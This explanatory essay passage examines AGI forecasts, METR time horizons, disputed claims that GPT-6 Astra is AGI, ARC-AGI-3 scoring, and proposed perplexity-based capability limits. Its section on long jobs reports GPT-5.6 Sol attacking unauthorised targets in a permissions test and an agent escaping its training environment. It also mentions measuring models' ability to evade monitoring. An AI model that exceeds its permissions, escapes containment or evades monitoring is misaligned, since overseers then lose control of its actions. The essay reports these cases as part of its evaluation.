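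Any judgment of these forecasts is still provisional. The economy does not yet double every two and a half years, so no forecast of transformative AI has come true. Crox corrected the model in 2025, when many forecasters already expected AGI around 2030, so the corrected model's agreement with current opinion is weaker evidence than it seems. The growth rate in Cotra's model was wrong, but it is not yet clear whether the brain was a good guide to the amount of computing required.

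### Measuring tasks instead of brains

Many forecasters now extrapolate from what AI systems can do. The most widely used measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks that take from a few seconds to many hours, then give the same tasks to a model. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results to find the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time. Task length is how long a person needs for the task, not how long the model works.

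Ryan Greenblatt used this measure in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He calculated that if the horizon doubles every 170 days, models will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. He thought AI might start to speed up AI research substantially at that point, but he wasn't confident about extending the trend that far.

Progress since then has been a little faster. In May 2026 METR found an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or nearly six doublings more:

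5.75 doublings × 170 days ≈ 2.7 years

That would bring month-long tasks within reach in early 2029, about half a year sooner than Greenblatt's calculation.

People tend to forecast slower progress than the trend implies. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2030 for reaching an 80% time horizon of eight hours, and its superforecasters gave 2028. If the time horizon doubles every 170 days from the Mythos result, it will reach eight hours by the end of 2026. Cotra wrote that her January 2026 forecast of time horizons already looked "clearly too conservative" by early March.

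Forecasters using this method still have to choose how long a task an AI must complete to count as human-level, and nobody knows the right length. A year may be too long, since few projects require one person to work for a year without dividing up the job. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project guesses the important threshold is between a few weeks and a few months. METR's tasks are also better defined than most jobs. They come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, whereas an employee may spend a week finding out what the client wants.

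The AI Futures Project also forecasts from the effect of AI on programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) tries to predict when there will be an "automated coder", an AI that can do all of an AI company's programming. One of its models takes the factor by which AI speeds up coding today, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated the current factor at 2, but treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest value the evidence allowed.

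The forecast depends heavily on the starting speed-up. Suppose an automated coder corresponds to a 17-fold speed-up, and the speed-up minus one doubles every six months. Starting from a twofold speed-up, that remainder has to grow from 1 to 16, which takes two years. Starting from 1.04-fold, it has to grow from 0.04 to 16, which takes more than four years. Like the anchors, this method depends on a number that nobody has measured well, but researchers can soon measure it better, whereas the amount of computing a brain does has been uncertain for decades.

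These calculations no longer use the brain, but they still rely on human performance. They measure time horizons in hours of human work and calculate the speed-up by comparing programmers who use AI with programmers who don't.

Cotra still uses the figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, but now to compare a model's learning with a child's. Anthropic's model Fable finished the video game Pokémon FireRed in June 2026 after about 50 hours of play, which she thought was close to the time a typical ten-year-old would need. By her figures, a child's brain would do 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP in that time, while a leading model uses perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Fable would have had to process 450 million tokens to use as much computing as the child, and Cotra concluded that Fable learned the game significantly more efficiently than a child would.

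Her comparison leaves out what each player had learned before starting, and it depends on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. If the brain runs at 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, Fable would have matched the child's computation after only 4.5 million tokens, or 25 a second, and the child might have been the more efficient player.

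## Have machines reached human level?

When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Brockman expects people to date AGI's creation to about this time, and perhaps to this model. A few days later Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, so both executives had a commercial reason to make these claims. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

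Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge the claim against, and that a high score on a test shows only that a system does well on that test. If Johnson is right, the evidence can't show that AGI has arrived or that it hasn't.

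The AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests researchers have proposed over the decades, and found that many had never been tried on Astra. For Turing's test, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Its list also includes ten tasks chosen by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and turning published proofs into a form a computer can check. Marcus and Brundage would treat success on eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality, although very few people, if any, could manage that many.

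The scores that OpenAI did publish are hard to interpret as percentages of human ability. Astra got 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions come from specialists in many fields, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. Probably no one alive could match Astra's score on the exam, since no one is an expert in all those fields, but a careful office worker might do better than Astra on OSWorld 2.0.

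### The case that human level came earlier

Seven months before Huang's announcement, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* that machines already had human-level intelligence. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear* (2026), they look for breadth across many subjects and enough depth in each, and judge machines by what they can do, as we judge one another. They don't require a system to be perfect, know everything, think as people do or surpass people, because nobody requires these things of a person. They conclude that if individual humans have general intelligence, large language models do too.

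Part of their evidence is a Turing test that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran in 2025. Judges chatted with a person and with the model GPT-4.5 at the same time, and picked the model as the human 73% of the time. But each round lasted only five minutes, and the model had instructions to play a particular character. Without those instructions, judges picked it as the human 36% of the time.

In a reply in *Nature*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus argued that statistical approximation is not general intelligence. Joscha Bach, who helped revive the goal of AGI, makes a more specific objection in Musser's article. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less than the entire internet. Bach is asking for data efficiency, and Chen and colleagues can answer that an expert who learned slowly is still an expert.

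Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who had called language models AGI in 2023, told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it can go on to master an open-ended range of other tasks. He doesn't claim this about people, who can lose language after brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess. Goertzel tried Astra and found that it was faster than he was but did only things he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

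Chen and colleagues are right that many objections to machine intelligence would also disqualify people. Their evidence supports the breadth of a model's abilities better than it supports the claim that a model can replace anyone, since a five-minute conversation reveals little about how a colleague would do over six months. The drop from 73% to 36% also shows how much a comparison with people can depend on the model's instructions.

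### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, the test that Brockman cited, shows this dependence more dramatically. It is the third generation of Chollet's ARC puzzles and consists of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out what the controls do, guess the goal and then reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scores players on how few actions they need, because it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

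To set the human baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for puzzle-solving ability. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results under two set-ups. In the standard one, Astra starts each move with only the notes it saved. The other uses OpenAI's tools, which keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise long sessions.

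| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | OpenAI's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had investigated a similar gap in July 2026, about five weeks before it released Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official set-up discarded the reasoning of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record of a game grew past 175,000 characters, the set-up also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletions, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The summaries may matter more than the preserved reasoning, at least for Astra, because the gap is just as large when Astra does no extra reasoning.

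People don't have their memory wiped after each move, which is a good reason to prefer the higher scores when comparing the model with them. ARC Prize keeps the standard set-up because it gives every company's model the same conditions, and because the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games by deciding for itself what to write down. In a third set-up, Astra could also write and run code, and it built a maze solver and a program for tracking guards. The human players had neither coding tools nor a notepad.

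The human score also depends on how it is measured. People can solve every game, so humanity as a whole scores 100%. The foundation's standard for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it. If four of ten players finish a level, in 30, 40, 50 and 60 actions, the standard is 45, and the six who didn't finish have no effect on it. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. Astra's 62.7% came from a different, semi-private set, but it suggests that even the handicapped Astra did better than a typical member of the public and worse than the standard the foundation chose.

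With OpenAI's tools and maximum effort, Astra beat the median on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions on average. The foundation found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games. Progress was also very fast. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

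These games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. But the result removes one of the clearest examples of something that ordinary people could learn quickly and machines could not. It also raises doubt about whether other apparent weaknesses are real. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on a set of puzzle games, although it had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. Much of this strange contrast came from a set-up that kept erasing the model's reasoning.

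### Where machines are ahead

An AI system can be far above human level at some tasks and far below it at others, an unevenness often called jaggedness. Mathematics is the clearest strength. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

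According to Live Science (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 hours of work, or 440 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. The result may show that machines are better than people at mathematics hour for hour, or that thousands of copies working at once can do what no individual has time for. Either way, the agents solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve. But the AGI Society points out that the solution came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and that OpenAI used Astra afterwards to formalise and verify the proof. Brockman and Huang were talking about Astra, and the combined achievements of several systems don't show that any one of them is general.

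Machines have also overtaken expert researchers at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions, but the same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so programming skill did not affect the result. Each run could use up to 40 hours on an H100 chip and 120 hours of elapsed time. Performance was compared with the best human attempt on each problem, drawn from 24 recruited experts, with at least two per problem.

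The experts typically used 2.3 times as much computing for experiments as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same scores. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much per run. The 2.3 figure is imprecise because it comes from only eight problems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. There were 24 experts in total, so the human standard on each problem is the best of about three people, not the best in the field.

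The speed of progress depends on how one measures it. The best models have doubled their advantage about every three months since December 2025, as measured by computing saved. Jaffe and Sherburn found no acceleration and a doubling time of 14.6 months when using the models' final scores. One likely reason for the difference is that the last few points of a score take the most computing to gain. A slightly better researcher may finish only a little higher but pass the expert's score much earlier, saving a great deal of computing.

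### Where they are behind

TasteVal gives the researcher a problem to work on, but models do worse when they have to judge which problems or plans are worth pursuing. Anthropic tested this with TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The model picks the proposal in each pair that it thinks experienced safety researchers preferred, so guessing scores 50%. Researchers would agree with the answers an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60% at its highest effort and 48% at its lowest. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

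The test has only 92 pairs, so random guessing would typically give a score about five percentage points away from 50%. Fable 5's 60% is only about twice that far above 50%, and a score slightly below 50% could easily be bad luck. The gap to 77% is too large for chance to explain.

The meaning of that distance is less clear. When the researchers first rated the proposals, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed their ratings and the organisers dropped the ones they felt unsure about. "Human level" on this task was therefore close to chance until the organisers selected for agreement. A model with better judgement than the researchers would also lose a point each time it disagreed with them, although nothing suggests this is why the models did badly.

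Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, tried not to rely on opinions. They gave six models the research literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals for what to do next, and compared these with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches. This too measures resemblance to people, because a brilliant idea that no one published in 2026 would count against the model that proposed it.

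*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar pattern in social science by comparing models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones, but mostly failed to come up with better questions. Machines do best after someone has stated the problem, as was also true in mathematics, where the Navier–Stokes problem had been precisely stated for 26 years.

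### Bodies and long jobs

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, once proposed testing a machine by having it walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Astra could not take this test by itself because it has no body. Driving is the physical skill with the most evidence. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million miles driven by its driverless cars and found that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But the cars still make mistakes that people rarely make. In the same month, California barred them from freeways because several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

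Long jobs give a mixed result. In METR's test, the Mythos preview succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person about three hours. If such a system failed at a constant rate, its chance of getting through a 40-hour job would be:

0.8^(40 / 3.1) ≈ 6%

This is too pessimistic for an agent that can notice and correct its mistakes, as people do. Agents that spent six days on the research questions of two unpublished papers did all the engineering without human help. But Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, according to figures the AGI Society collected. That would be a poor record for a person running routine business processes.

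An employer also has to trust a worker to stay within the limits of a job. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, attacked unauthorised targets 48% of the time, and Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will stay within its limits elsewhere. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in the month it released Astra, after an agent escaped from the closed environment where it was training.

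### Is the target behind us or still ahead?

Shulman and Bostrom remarked in 2012 that machines were unlikely to perform at a uniformly human level. Computers passed people at arithmetic in the 1940s and at chess in 1997. In 2026 they solved problems that the world's mathematicians had failed to solve, but they were still worse than a good professor at choosing research questions. If machines reach human level in the last ability many years after the first, no machine will ever be at just human level in everything. By the time machines match an eight-year-old at their weakest skill, they will be far better than every adult at most other things.

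One conclusion is that machines have been passing human level one ability at a time, and that it is no longer a useful target. The results on ARC-AGI-3 support this, because the same model scores above or below "human" depending on its memory settings and which humans it is compared with. On this reading, Brockman and Walsh can both be right, and the only useful question is what a given system can do in a given job.

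The other conclusion is that machines still lack precisely the abilities that "general" referred to. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, argues that AI can do any work people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving people with the essential but hard-to-describe work between tasks. He points to programming. In 2025 many people expected engineers to be obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, and they still need engineers. His group's research on AI agents found limits in their creativity and judgement, though he accepts that developers may overcome these soon.

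This second view applies an old standard, though people often accuse its defenders of moving the goalposts. McCarthy already thought in 1998 that programs would fall short of human level until they decided for themselves what was relevant. Choosing a question or judging a proposal requires the same kind of decision. So does learning a job by doing it, and models still don't learn continually.

The word "general" risks coming to mean whatever machines can't yet do. ARC Prize expected efficient exploration of new games to separate people from machines, but leading models' scores on those games rose from under 1% to nearly 100% within months. People who think the remaining gaps are different should name the tasks in advance, as Marcus and Brundage did. Walsh's bet about the eight-year-old would be more informative if he specified the trivial things.

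On the evidence of 2026, the second view better describes what is missing, because weaknesses in choosing research questions appear in several fields and with different methods. The first view is right about the label "human level", which doesn't mark a point that a system crosses on a particular day. Huang's statement that AGI "has arrived" is therefore too vague to be true or false without a definition.

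### Limits measured against people

Less than three months after Brockman welcomed the AGI era, he and Altman proposed using the comparison with people for a new purpose, to limit how capable superintelligence becomes. Their proposal appeared in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. According to Constantin, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

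Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't. In a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Stephen Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since they do say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but no company can break the rule until someone sets a number.

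For the number, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI mostly harnesses one simple process, training a network to predict a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text it hasn't seen:

perplexity = 2^(average number of bits of surprise per token)

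A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity instead, which is three bits per token in this example, and call it the pre-training loss.

Perplexity is defined without reference to people, and adding a human reference point would be awkward. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people are worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3. By perplexity, then, machines passed human level years before anyone thought they could do an engineer's job. When OpenAI published its perplexity scores, Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A limit on perplexity could stop models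 from getting better at prediction, but no one knows how far above people it would leave the models.

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own curve, but he sees three drawbacks in using the loss as a limit. One is that the loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as programming and gets rewards for success. A Chinese report, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026), gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on the loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

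OpenAI's models make the problem look worse. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2, from late 2025, had hardly improved on the loss of GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. A limit set at GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed most of what OpenAI released in those years. Vladimir Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that among models that anyone can download, ability at the same perplexity still rose about half as fast as it did among the best models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

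Another drawback, Kaplan says, is that a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as able. He also says that if a rule limits only the first stage of training, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

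In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026), the writer Mike Brock objects to the assumption behind any such limit, that intelligence comes in amounts. He recalls that the psychologist Edwin Boring, explaining the new intelligence tests in 1923, defined intelligence as whatever the tests test, and argues that nobody has since shown it to be a quantity. The objection matters in practice when a system's abilities are uneven. A system that is far better than people at proofs but worse at choosing questions isn't smarter than people by any single amount that a rule could limit.

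Kaplan would track three things besides the loss, according to 凤凰网科技: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Measuring evasion means comparing a model with particular people and their tools at one job, so it doesn't require a scale of intelligence. A model could evade monitoring and still fail at tasks an eight-year-old finds easy.
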